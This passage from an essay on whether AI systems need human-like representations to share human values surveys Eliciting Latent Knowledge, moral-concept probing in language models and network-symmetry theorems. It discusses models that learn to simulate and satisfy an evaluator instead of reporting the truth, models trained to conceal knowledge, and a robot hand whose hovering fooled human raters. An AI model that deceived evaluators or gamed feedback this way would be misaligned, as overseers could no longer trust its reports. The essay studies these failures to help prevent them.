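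Christiano and colleagues tried many ways to favour the translator, and for each one found a possible case in which it would fail. One way was to penalise complicated reporters. The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the AI's variables. If those variables describe solid objects, the definitions are short and the penalty favours the translator. If they describe atoms or quantum fields, the definitions may become so long that the simulator is simpler.

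This is a good argument that human-like representations are helpful. The closer the AI's concepts are to people's, the simpler the translator, and the more likely ordinary training is to find it. It doesn't show that they are necessary, because developers might find another way to favour the translator.

Another idea was to penalise a reporter for waiting until the AI has predicted the whole video, since only the simulator should need to wait. This fails if a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera shows a false picture, people are certain to see nothing wrong, but whether the diamond will disappear is still open, so the reporter can predict people's beliefs before it can work out the truth.

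Nobody has yet found a method that guarantees a translator. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors worked, held a competition for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for the most promising. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one large class of methods cannot guarantee a solution. Suppose developers reward a system only for its answers, and the feedback is correct throughout training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If their method does not distinguish between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the feedback contains errors that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the best possible score simulates the evaluator.

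The proof shows that simulators may result, not that they usually do, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. But it bears directly on whether shared representations would be enough. Even if the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, as Friedl and colleagues assume, honest answers are not guaranteed.

Experiments on current models are more encouraging, but they test an easier problem. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3 models, which have learned facts about politically sensitive topics but have also learned to conceal them. The methods that best brought out the facts were writing the first words of the model's answer, giving it a few examples to follow, and training it further to be honest. However, the researchers already knew the facts and could check the answers, which the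 developers of the vault can't do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. It proposes training them under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that they will learn to answer as an ideal evaluator would want.

Christiano now favours the more ambitious approach of explaining mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, then using the explanation to predict when its answers will stop being truthful. In *returning to arc* (2026), he estimates about a 10% chance that the Alignment Research Center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

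### A translation does not need a likeness

All of these problems are about finding the right map between models, and such a map can exist even when the models look nothing alike. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove this for a certain kind of concept in *Natural Latents*. Suppose a pair of old friends wrote two letters in different years, and either letter alone is enough to show that they are friends. If a machine's variables account for everything the two letters have in common, then those variables determine whether the writers are friends, even if the machine has no variable for friendship.

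Let X₁ and X₂ be the letters, F the friendship and M the machine's variables. The assumptions are that F = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known. Given M, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are therefore independent too. But both equal F, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither can vary. So once M is known, F has just one possible value.

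The machine's variables can be very strange. M could be a list of every ink mark in the first letter, since that list accounts for anything the two letters share. A similarity matrix computed from ink marks would probably group letters by handwriting and length and would correlate poorly with a human one. Even so, the friendship could be determined from the list. The theorem needs F to be recoverable from each letter because, if the first letter didn't reveal the friendship, a machine that stored only its ink marks couldn't determine it.

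The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. It also leaves out some of the values that matter most. A single smile doesn't reveal whether someone is happy or pretending, so happiness may fail the condition. Wentworth and Lorell say plainly that concepts of the right kind don't always exist. They give temperature as a clear case, because almost any part of a gas in equilibrium is enough to measure it. (Whether different minds tend to settle on the same concepts anyway is the subject of the natural abstraction hypothesis.)

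Translation can also be enough to recover what people value from their feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person judges behaviour by its features, each with a weight:

G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) R(ω).

Here ξ is what the system did, λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly feature ω is present in it, and R(ω) is how much the person likes that feature. But the person's feedback depends on the features they *believe* are present.

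In a well-known case, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball because they thought it had grasped it. Suppose they gave such a video a score of 1. A system that treats the score as a rating of what the hand actually did learns that being in front of the ball is worth 1. If the system instead knows that the people thought they saw a grasp, it learns that grasping is worth 1 and that only being in front of the ball is worth 0.

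The system doesn't have to use people's features for this. Suppose it has no feature for "grasped" but measures the pressure on each of two fingertips, and the strength of the grasp is the average of the two. The weight of 1 on grasping then becomes a weight of 0.5 on each fingertip, and the system can score any behaviour correctly. Lang and Forré prove that a linear translation of this kind is enough if it also correctly captures people's beliefs about what they see, and if the feedback is varied enough. If every video of a grasp also showed an undamaged ball, for example, it would be impossible to tell from the scores whether people liked the grasp or the undamaged ball. The system therefore needs a translation and a model of what people believe, but its own similarity matrix can be anything.

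A defender of the matching reading might answer that a system with a good translation does have a human-like representation, the one the translation produces. Similarities measured on that output might look human. But a translation of one concept, such as honesty, yields a single number for each situation, which is far less than a person's whole structure of similarities. And if "human-like representations" means only that the translation's output is human-like, the claim is no longer about how the system models the world.

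### Concepts with no counterpart

Another difficulty for the translation reading is that a human concept may refer to nothing. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If a machine has a better model of the world, that model will contain no ghosts. The term *ontological crisis* often refers to this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term for cases in which objects people value turn out not to be part of better models.

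A machine may not need the human concept to respect such a value. One that believed in ghosts would fail this person much as the observer who shared Alice's mistake would fail her. It would spend the person's money on making ghosts comfortable, although ghosts do not exist.

Wentworth suggests that a good map should return an error when a concept has no counterpart, instead of supplying the nearest match. Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent whose goal matches nothing in its model will either fail or keep searching for a match. If the agent is powerful, failing is safer, because a search for something that doesn't exist, such as ghosts, has no natural end.

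An error message leaves open what the machine should do next. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Abram Demski argues against a general rule for this, because how to respond when something a person values turns out not to be real depends on what that person wants. People have plenty of practice with such discoveries, and a machine could learn which responses they approve of on reflection, which may not be their usual ones. Demski adds that a person may have good reason to distrust the machine's model, so replacing their beliefs with the machine's doesn't necessarily help them.

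Another commenter proposes that people have always had a rough set of states and many hypotheses about how the world fills them in, rather than a single fixed model. Each hypothesis comes with its own map back to the rough states, so people's values remain defined whichever hypothesis is true. This proposal works for a corridor that is longer than expected, but less well for ghosts if "ghost" is one of the rough states.

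Concepts that split may cause more trouble than concepts that refer to nothing. For most of history, when either the heart or the brain stopped for good, the other soon did too, so nobody needed to say which of the two made someone dead. Then ventilators could keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain would never work again. A map fitted to the old cases might have scored this patient about 0.5, like the middle cell of de Blanc's corridor. No further fact about hearts or brains could show which of them the word "alive" had always meant, so people had to argue about it and decide. A machine that finds a similar split in another human concept should leave the decision to people, so it must be able to explain the split in terms they understand.

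## Whether moral concepts can be learned without sharing the human outlook

A translation from a machine's variables into a human concept has to work on cases that nobody used to build it. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to doubt that this is possible for moral concepts. He argued that the things people call cruel or kind may have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. If so, only someone who understands the concern behind the word can tell whether it applies to a new case. This argument comes closer than any other to showing that human-like representations are strictly necessary, because it implies that an outsider might never learn the concept, whereas a badly chosen kernel only makes learning slow.

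### What cruel acts have in common

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes an example from the philosopher Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt, or forget to invite a friend to a party. These acts don't all cause physical pain, since the forgotten friend feels none, and causing pain isn't always cruel, as when a doctor performs a spinal tap. The acts don't all involve an intention to hurt either, since the friend was left out by mistake.

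Adding more facts doesn't obviously help. In an example from Simon Kirchin, an adult has some chocolate that a young child badly wants:

| Are her teeth at risk? | Has someone just hurt her feelings? | The kinder act |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Share it |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Share it |

A fourth or fifth fact could reverse the answer again. In every row, the kinder act is the one that does the child more good, but "good" is itself an evaluative word.

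The shapelessness thesis holds that the things that fall under an evaluative concept share no similarity that anyone could describe in non-evaluative terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument using the word "lewd". If "lewd" just combined a neutral description with disapproval, an outsider who couldn't imagine the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description and apply the word exactly as insiders do, including to new cases. Many people find that implausible and conclude that no neutral description matches the word.

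The shapelessness thesis is compatible with the usual view that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. A complete neutral record of the world would therefore contain every difference that matters to human values, and a machine with that record would satisfy the distinctions reading. Shapelessness is a problem for the translation reading, because the cruel acts in the record might form no pattern that a machine could extend to new acts without first understanding cruelty.

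### Possible, unlikely or impossible

McDowell wrote only that "there may be no way" to group such acts in neutral terms. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that this is impossible. The strongest conclusion anyone openly defends is that moral concepts may be shapeless, which leaves open the possibility that they aren't.

A neutral pattern might fit all cruel acts without being part of what "cruel" means. Similarly, water is H₂O, but chemists had to discover this because nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of "water". A system that learns from examples doesn't need the pattern to be part of the word's meaning, so the argument would rule out learning the concept this way only if there were no pattern to discover.

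Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, describes a position between these two. On this view, a neutral pattern exists, but it is so hard to detect that an outsider is very unlikely to apply the word correctly without engaging with the insiders' evaluations. That this is unlikely rather than impossible matters a lot for a machine, because a pattern too complicated for a visiting anthropologist might not be too complicated for a system that has read millions of books.

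Väyrynen also argues that the difficulty is not specific to values. Philosophers have struggled to define "horse" or "red" without using the word or an equivalent, and "painful" probably has the same problem. Yet children and image classifiers both learn to recognise new horses from examples. A concept can therefore be learnable even if it has no definition in other terms.

### Finite learners and the patterns they need

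In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness. They point out that moral verdicts respond to plain facts. Someone hears that a promise was broken and thinks it was wrong. They change their mind when they learn that breaking it saved a life, and change it back when they learn that it cost many more lives. The verdict reverses twice, as in the chocolate example, but each time because of a fact that anyone could state neutrally.

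Their main argument, as Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is that people learn a word from finitely many examples and then apply it to new cases, so the examples must share a pattern that people can pick up. For instance, 30 yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion. No child hears a billion verdicts on kindness, so a child who can judge new situations must be relying on something that many situations share.

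The pattern may be complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games still share an either-or feature, such as "has F₁ or F₂ or F₃". This feature must do more than list every existing game, since a list wouldn't help anyone recognise a new one.

Tsu collects several answers to the learning argument, including Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case somebody should have written it down by now. But a learner can learn a pattern without being able to state it. For example, most people can recognise a friend's walk but would struggle to describe it.

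On other answers, learners don't need a feature common to every case. According to Eleanor Rosch, people learn what typical members of a category are like, which may explain why they recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds. John Horty proposes that people learn rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". These are good objections to the claim that every concept has a single unifying feature, but they do little to show that machines can't learn moral concepts, since a machine can learn typical cases and exceptions too.

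Jade is a harder case for Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure, but people apply it consistently to both. Tsu points out that whether the two count as similar depends on the measure of similarity, much as a learner's predictions depend on its kernel.

This exposes a gap in the argument from finite examples. Children learn "cruel" from a few cases, but perhaps only because they start with the right sense of similarity. A child who is already upset when others cry may notice at once what a kicked dog and a forgotten guest have in common. The child's success shows that there is a pattern for learners like that child, but not that a learner with no such reactions could find it from the same examples.

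### Sharing a concern or understanding it

McDowell's explanation of how people learn moral words relies on shared reactions. He borrows Wittgenstein's phrase "forms of life" for the common interests, feelings and sense of what matters that lead members of a community to apply a word in the same way. Tsu illustrates this with an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone would call them pious.

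On this view, the similarity lies in how people respond to the acts. That may well be right, but an observer can study those responses too. The foreigner could ask why the old man is dancing, learn that he wants his parents to feel young, and correctly predict that the neighbours would also admire a daughter who pretends to need her mother's advice. To do this, the foreigner has to understand what the neighbours care about, but doesn't have to care about it too.

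The outsider in the argument about "lewd" can't engage with the insiders' morality even in imagination, but many real outsiders can. An atheist who has studied a religion may be very good at telling which remarks believers will find blasphemous, while thinking that nothing really is blasphemous. So McDowell's argument, if it works, supports the modelling reading, on which a system has to represent how people evaluate a situation. It doesn't show that the system's own similarity structure must match theirs.

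A defender of McDowell could object that the atheist has learned only what believers *call* blasphemous, and believers can misapply their own standards. A community may fail for centuries to see that some of its customs are cruel, and a system that only predicted its verdicts would repeat the error. This is a fair objection to simple prediction, but people correct such errors by noticing facts they had overlooked and by arguing about what their concern for others implies. A system that understood that concern well enough could follow those arguments and might even anticipate them.

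### When concepts depend on values

Rane and colleagues argue that a system must share people's concepts before it can learn their values. Robert Miles argues nearly the reverse in his essay *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*.

Miles disputes the hope behind the diamond vault example, which is that if a system could answer factual questions honestly, people could judge its plans by their own values without having to teach it those values. Developers would train it on questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and leave out questions like "Should we go ahead with this plan?" Miles argues that such training can't teach the system how to extend human concepts to situations far from those in the training data. When people meet something new enough, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on what they value, and the training data leaves out that information.

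Suppose two women each own a diamond and have always agreed about what counts as a diamond being in its vault. One bought hers as an investment, while the other inherited hers from her grandmother. A thief replaces both stones with copies identical atom for atom. The investor may say that her diamond is still there for all practical purposes, since it will sell for the same price. The granddaughter will say that hers is gone. Their earlier answers could not have revealed this difference, but a system that knew why each woman kept her diamond could have predicted it.

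The example also shows that the problem extends beyond openly evaluative words like "cruel" and "kind." If Miles is right, even the concepts in a claim that sounds purely factual, such as "the diamond is in the vault," depend on human purposes once the situation becomes strange enough.

The essay argues for this claim but doesn't prove it. A system that recognises an unfamiliar case could also avoid the problem by describing the copying process and asking the owner what she thinks. This only works if the system can tell which unfamiliar details she would want to hear about, which again requires some idea of what she values.

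But a system could learn concepts and values together. Rane and colleagues' method inferred Alice's preference and her map of the city at the same time, with each helping to explain the other. Similarly, a system could learn what people mean by "diamond" along with why they care about diamonds. Miles's argument counts against a system that learns human concepts while ignoring human values, but it doesn't show that the system must hold those values itself.

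### Moral concepts inside language models

Language models are an imperfect test of McDowell's argument. They have no upbringing, so they can't have learned moral words as children do. But they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people praise, blame and argue, so they aren't outsiders who see only neutral facts. If a model applies "cruel" correctly, its success would count against the idea that only someone who shares human life can learn the word's evaluative pattern. It wouldn't refute the shapelessness thesis, because the model may have learned the evaluative pattern itself.

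Two studies from 2026 looked for moral concepts in models' internal activity. Both used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a handful of kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers 14 models, seven trained only to predict text and the same seven after further training to follow instructions. The researchers collected about 200 short scenarios for each concern. They averaged a model's internal activity over the scenarios about, say, loyalty, and subtracted its average over contrasting scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and researchers can score any new text by how far the model's activity on that text lies along it.

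They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The posts played no part in finding the directions, so this was a test on new cases. In all 35 combinations of a text-prediction model and a concern, the direction separated the relevant posts from the comparison texts, but the separation was often weak. A useless direction would give the relevant text the higher score 50% of the time. The study reports only that every combination exceeded 55%, and it used whichever layer of the network worked best.

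Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined three smaller models from the OLMo family. The main experiments used six linear classifiers, one for each of the five concerns above and one for liberty. Each classifier learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. In the 1-billion-parameter model, all six reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. However, with at most 16 test sentences per concern, a classifier with a true accuracy of about 79% could still score 100%.

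The relations between the six directions are more informative. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, it was 0.013. So the model represents the moral concerns as related but distinct, rather than using a single direction for "something moral is going on". Reblitz-Richardson concedes that the similarity might come from emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be upsetting and the study didn't control for this.

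Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The models showed no sign of this grouping. Care and sanctity paired up most consistently, although they belong to different groups. The test was very weak because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10. If a larger study confirmed the finding, it would show that people's moral concepts can be easily read from a model that arranges them differently, which the translation reading allows and the matching reading rules out.

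Neither study shows that a model shares a human outlook. The classifiers for tense and topic also worked perfectly, and detecting tense doesn't require an outlook. More importantly, the classifiers detect which concern a text is about, whereas McDowell's argument is about reaching the right verdict. One of Reblitz-Richardson's 300 dilemmas describes a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. A classifier can detect that the case involves both care and authority without any information about whether the nurse did right.

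The dilemmas suggest that the models encode more than a list of concerns. On average, the directions for the two concerns in conflict, such as care and authority, accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's own direction, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as encoding the particular conflict, but some of it may reflect ordinary features of the stories, especially since each dilemma classifier had only 20 pairs of texts in total for training and testing.

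### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

A skilled bully knows which remark will humiliate a sensitive classmate. He can recognise cruelty in new cases, perhaps better than a kind but clumsy person can, and he uses this ability to be cruel. A machine could likewise represent everything people count as wrong and give it no weight when choosing what to do.

McDowell's opponents can easily explain the bully. On their view, as Roberts describes it, a value judgment combines sensitivity to some feature of the world with a tendency to react to it with a certain attitude. The bully has the sensitivity but lacks the usual attitude. McDowell denies that the two can be separated so neatly. He was sympathetic to Socrates's idea that virtue is knowledge, which implies that someone who fully saw what kindness required would be moved to act on it. If so, the bully's view of his classmate is missing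 something. But a test of his predictions wouldn't reveal what is missing, because he predicts perfectly well what other people will call cruel.

Researchers can test whether a model's moral representations at least affect what it does. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did this by adding the direction that represents a moral concern to a model's internal activity while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's answers gave that concern more weight, roughly in proportion to the amount added. Subtracting the direction gave the concern less weight. The representations influence the model's answers, but a questionnaire measures what a model says it values. The paper cites earlier work in which models' judgments of concrete cases didn't fit the abstract principles they endorsed, and in which models adapted their moral justifications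 to the user's apparent identity. The language models in Wynn and colleagues' game did choose well, but the game used a list of 50 everyday actions and the models were instructed to earn the highest reward.

The gap between knowing and caring is a decisive objection to the claim that human-like representations are *sufficient* for value alignment. The bully is human, so his representations are as human-like as anyone's, and he still doesn't act on the values that most people share. But his case is not evidence against the claim that such representations are *necessary*. Evidence against that claim would be a system that reliably acts well in new situations although it represents them quite differently from people.

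Caring without knowing isn't enough either. A well-meaning tourist who doesn't know what his hosts find insulting will keep insulting them. He needs to learn what offends them and why, and a good guide can teach him this even though he didn't grow up there.

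## The same behaviour from different internal representations

A clear counterexample to the necessity claim would be a system that does what people want in every situation, old or new, but whose internal representations have a similarity structure nothing like theirs. Nobody has built one for human values as a whole. But *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that in a simple kind of neural network, the network's behaviour puts almost no limit on which items it represents as similar. If one such network shared people's values, countless others would behave identically but represent quite different items as similar.

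### Undoing a change one layer later

The network has two layers, and all it does is multiply and add:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The input x is a list of numbers that describes, say, an action. The weights W₁ turn it into the hidden representation h = W₁x, and the readout weights W₂ turn h into the output ŷ. Now take any invertible matrix Q, which means that another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace W₁ with QW₁, and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is then

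W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before. The hidden representation has changed from h to Qh, but the next layer reverses the change. This works for every possible x, so the two networks also agree on inputs that nobody has tried.

Suppose a network has to judge two actions, returning a lost wallet and keeping it. The input is (1, 0) for returning and (0, 1) for keeping. The first output is the score for "acceptable" and the second is the score for "unacceptable". In the simplest correct network, both layers pass their input on unchanged, so Q is the identity matrix I. The hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

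For a second network, let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1). Its inverse, the new readout, has the rows (1, −10) and (0, 10).

| | Return the wallet | Keep the wallet | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, first network | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Hidden state, second network | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 |
| Output of both networks | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The second network's readout for keeping the wallet is 1 × 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0 for "acceptable" and 10 × 0.1 = 1 for "unacceptable". The network represents the two actions almost identically but correctly classifies one as acceptable and the other as unacceptable.

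Getting different behaviour from the same representation is just as easy. If we swap the two rows of the first network's readout and leave its hidden layer alone, it outputs approval for keeping lost wallets and disapproval for returning them, but its similarity matrix doesn't change. Like the skilled bully, the altered network differs from a decent judge only in how it uses the representation.

### How little the task demands

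Braun and colleagues show how freely the hidden layer can vary in a network that sorts 16 items, such as a pea, into a hierarchy of categories, such as plants and animals. They chose the weights so that the table of hidden activity, displayed as a picture, showed an elephant, and the network still solved the task.

The same freedom applies to the 50 actions in the Princeton experiments. If a network has one input per action, its similarity matrix can be any table that meets a mild mathematical condition (positive definiteness). The condition is met, for example, if every action has a similarity of 1 to itself and each of the 1,225 pairs has any similarity between 0 and 0.02. A developer can therefore build one network that orders the pairs by similarity as people do, for a rank correlation of 1, and another that reverses the order, for a rank correlation of −1. Both networks can give all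 50 actions the same ratings as people do.

These networks only memorise, because they can't handle an action that has no input of its own. But Q also cancels when the inputs describe features of an action, such as whether somebody gets hurt. The original and transformed networks will then give the same outputs even for new actions with new combinations of features. When there are more actions than features, the similarity matrix is more constrained, but it can still vary widely.

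Q must still preserve the information the task needs. If the 0.1 in the second network were 0, both actions would have the hidden state (1, 0), and no readout could give them different verdicts. This is the requirement under the distinctions reading, and Braun and colleagues similarly say that the input weights must preserve enough information for the readout to solve the task.

Braun and colleagues examined the networks that solve a first task and, among those, have the lowest error on a second set of data that played no part in the first. These networks can still have almost any hidden representation, because the error depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't affect. This addresses a version of the reply that a defender of the matching reading will probably make, that value alignment is about new situations and human-like networks may be the ones that handle them well. Robustness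 to input errors doesn't determine the representation either. If a faulty sensor turns the input for returning the wallet into (1, 0.05), both networks output (1, 0.05).

These two networks always behave the same way, as long as nobody changes their weights. So it isn't true in general that systems with different workings will behave differently after agreeing on every test, a possibility that the example of the two sorting programs left open.

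### Large weights and small errors

The condition about weights matters because the second network's two hidden states differ by only 0.1. Its readout has to multiply that difference by 10, which also multiplies any error by 10.

Developers often round a network's weights to save memory. If they round to the nearest half, the first network doesn't change. In the second, the 0.1 becomes 0, both actions get the same hidden state, and the network classifies keeping a lost wallet as acceptable.

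Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this. When small random errors disturb the weights, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. (The exact form assumes a convenient scale for the errors in each layer.) The first network scores 2 + 2 = 4. The second scores 2.01 + 201 = 203.01.

Robustness to errors in the weights therefore fixes the similarity matrix. The networks with the lowest score may differ by a rotation or reflection of their hidden states, but they all have the same similarities. This is a good reply to the objection, because real systems may need such robustness. Connections between brain cells are noisy, and common training methods penalise large weights, which has a similar effect on artificial networks. The similarities in real networks may therefore be much less free to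 vary than the theorem about Q suggests.

But the most robust similarities are those that suit the task, whether or not people share them. When the inputs are independent, as in the wallet example, the most robust similarity matrix is the square root of YᵀY, the table of similarities between the correct outputs. The correct outputs for the two wallet actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a similarity of 0, so the most robust network treats the actions as unrelated. In the invented ratings near the start, people gave this pair 0.3. A network that copied those ratings would score about 4.2, slightly worse than the most robust network's 4.

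The mismatch can be much larger. If two actions have the same correct output, the most robust network gives them the same hidden state. A network that only has to label actions as acceptable or unacceptable would represent paying a taxi driver and returning a wallet identically, which no person does. In the 16-item task, where the output lists every category an item belongs to, the most robust similarities instead follow the hierarchy.

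This partly supports the view that AI systems must represent the world as humans do to share human values. If a system's task included human values in all their detail, robustness would push the similarities in its representations towards those the values imply, giving it a structure that fits human values. The learning argument also favours such a structure. But the system still wouldn't need to match people's similarity judgments in general.

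### Networks with nonlinear neurons

Practical networks do more than multiply and add, so Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, to recognise handwritten digits. They then reshaped the network's hidden activity for 1,024 training images until it looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the label the network gave any image in the training set.

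A network's labels are easier to preserve than its exact outputs, but some changes preserve both. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, add neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. In the experiments, the changed networks were no worse at recognising new digits but were more sensitive to errors in their weights, as the linear theory predicts.

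Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, have since proved how far such changes can go in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their result covers any table of similarities, such as people's ratings of how similar 50 actions are to one another. Two networks can compute exactly the same function while the similarities between their internal representations have a correlation with that table arbitrarily close to 1 in one network and to −1 in the other. For 50 actions, this holds for almost any inputs of at least 49 numbers each, and it takes at most 1,224 more hidden neurons than the function needs.

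Many of the added neurons have no effect on the output, so one could fairly object that they shouldn't count as part of how a network represents an action. Theiss and colleagues separate this idle part of the representation from the part that affects the output, and show that choosing the smallest possible weights removes the idle part. Under some further conditions, this leaves only one possible similarity matrix, in which each feature counts according to how much it contributes to the function the network computes.

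Networks with no idle neurons can still perform the same task using different internal representations. Theiss and colleagues also trained networks with just two hidden neurons to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six solutions in two families, and the similarity matrices from different families were almost uncorrelated. The families compute different functions that agree on this task, so the task didn't determine the representation.

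Recurrent neural networks, which process their input step by step, can also solve the same task in different ways internally. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that networks reached different internal solutions to the same tasks when researchers penalised each new network for activity that resembled that of earlier ones.

This concerns only which networks are possible. Large models trained on similar data might still develop similar internal representations in practice, but behaving the same way would not by itself guarantee this.

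### When one kind of similarity implies the other

The two wallet networks look very different by cosine similarity, but anyone who knows Q can work out either hidden state from the other. In that sense they contain the same information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build their definitions on this idea. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two systems' representations of an input X, and let Y be the correct answer to some task. The representations are *functionally similar* for that task if

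I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

which means that someone who knows one representation would learn nothing more about Y from the other. They are *representationally similar* if the same holds for the input itself:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. If two representations contain the same information about the whole input, they contain the same information about anything that can be computed from it. But functionally similar representations need not be representationally similar. Suppose two robots both encode whether an object is a keepsake, but one also encodes its colour and the other its weight. They are functionally similar for sorting keepsakes, but neither robot's representation determines the other's.

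Almudévar and Ortega's result is consistent with the example of the network that approves of keeping lost wallets, which had the same representation as a correct network but the opposite behaviour. Functional similarity here means that two representations would support the same answers *given perfect readouts*, and the misbehaving network has a bad readout. The result therefore implies that a system with human-like representations has the information it would need to behave well, but not that it will do so.

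Their definitions also explain the difference between matching and translation in terms of which mappings between two representations a researcher allows. The two wallet networks are perfectly similar if any linear map is allowed, but dissimilar if only rotations and uniform scaling are. For simple networks, Almudévar and Ortega found that the score based on rotations and scaling explained 91% of the variation in the score from comparing similarity matrices. The matching reading therefore amounts to a translation reading that allows very few mappings.

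Researchers disagree about when two representations count as equivalent, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Some require only that an invertible linear map connects them, because the next layer could undo that map. Others accept little more than rotations, because stretching a representation changes how a network trains. The first view seems right for a trained network, because stretching doesn't change what the network does if the next layer undoes it.

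Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 image-recognition models, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. When representational similarity was close to 1, functional similarity was almost always high. But functional similarity was often high even when representational similarity was low. They compared only models of the same broad type and included no transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

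Functional similarity also carries over from detailed tasks to coarser ones, but not the other way. Two systems with the same information about how people rate actions on ten values also have the same information about whether the average rating is below 50, but two systems that match only on whether the average is below 50 may differ on all ten values. Detailed questions are therefore more informative than a pass-or-fail test for inferring what a system represents from its behaviour.

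Klabunde and colleagues warn that researchers generally can't expect measures of outputs and measures of representations to correlate. If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference. But similar behaviour doesn't show that the representations are similar, and it may only mean that the test was easy.

### Which readings survive

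The matching reading fails as a condition on what a system does. If a network of the kinds these theorems cover conforms to human values, another network conforms equally well in every situation and can have a similarity matrix very unlike people's. The proofs don't cover a large language model as a whole, but one of the changes carries over directly, because neurons with outgoing weights of zero can't affect the output of a deep network either.

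The distinctions reading is stronger because it states the limit on Q. The modelling reading still holds where the right action depends on what somebody believes. If the robot should respond to "throw out all the paper" differently depending on whether the woman has forgotten the drawing, its hidden states must differ between those two cases.

The translation reading also still holds, since the second wallet network's readout translates hidden states that look almost identical into a human verdict. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a result that guarantees a simple translation between two models, for a large class of models that includes language models. If the two models give exactly the same probabilities to every output for every input, and their representations are varied enough, then an invertible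 linear map connects their final representations.

Testing can't establish that two models agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that near agreement doesn't guarantee similar representations. They constructed pairs of models whose outputs became more and more alike, until a standard measure of the difference had fallen from 0.89 to 0.0001. But a score for how well a linear map could align their representations, where 1 is perfect, never rose above 0.001. They also trained the same image classifier twice. The two versions had almost the same error on test images, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one version's representations and between cars and horses in the other's.

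A translation of a network's internal representations can also become outdated when the network's weights change. Braun and colleagues fitted a readout to a network's hidden layer, then let the weights drift among settings that all solved the task equally well. The readout soon failed, even though the network still performed the task. A developer who has found where a model represents honesty may have to look again after further training, even if the model's answers haven't changed.

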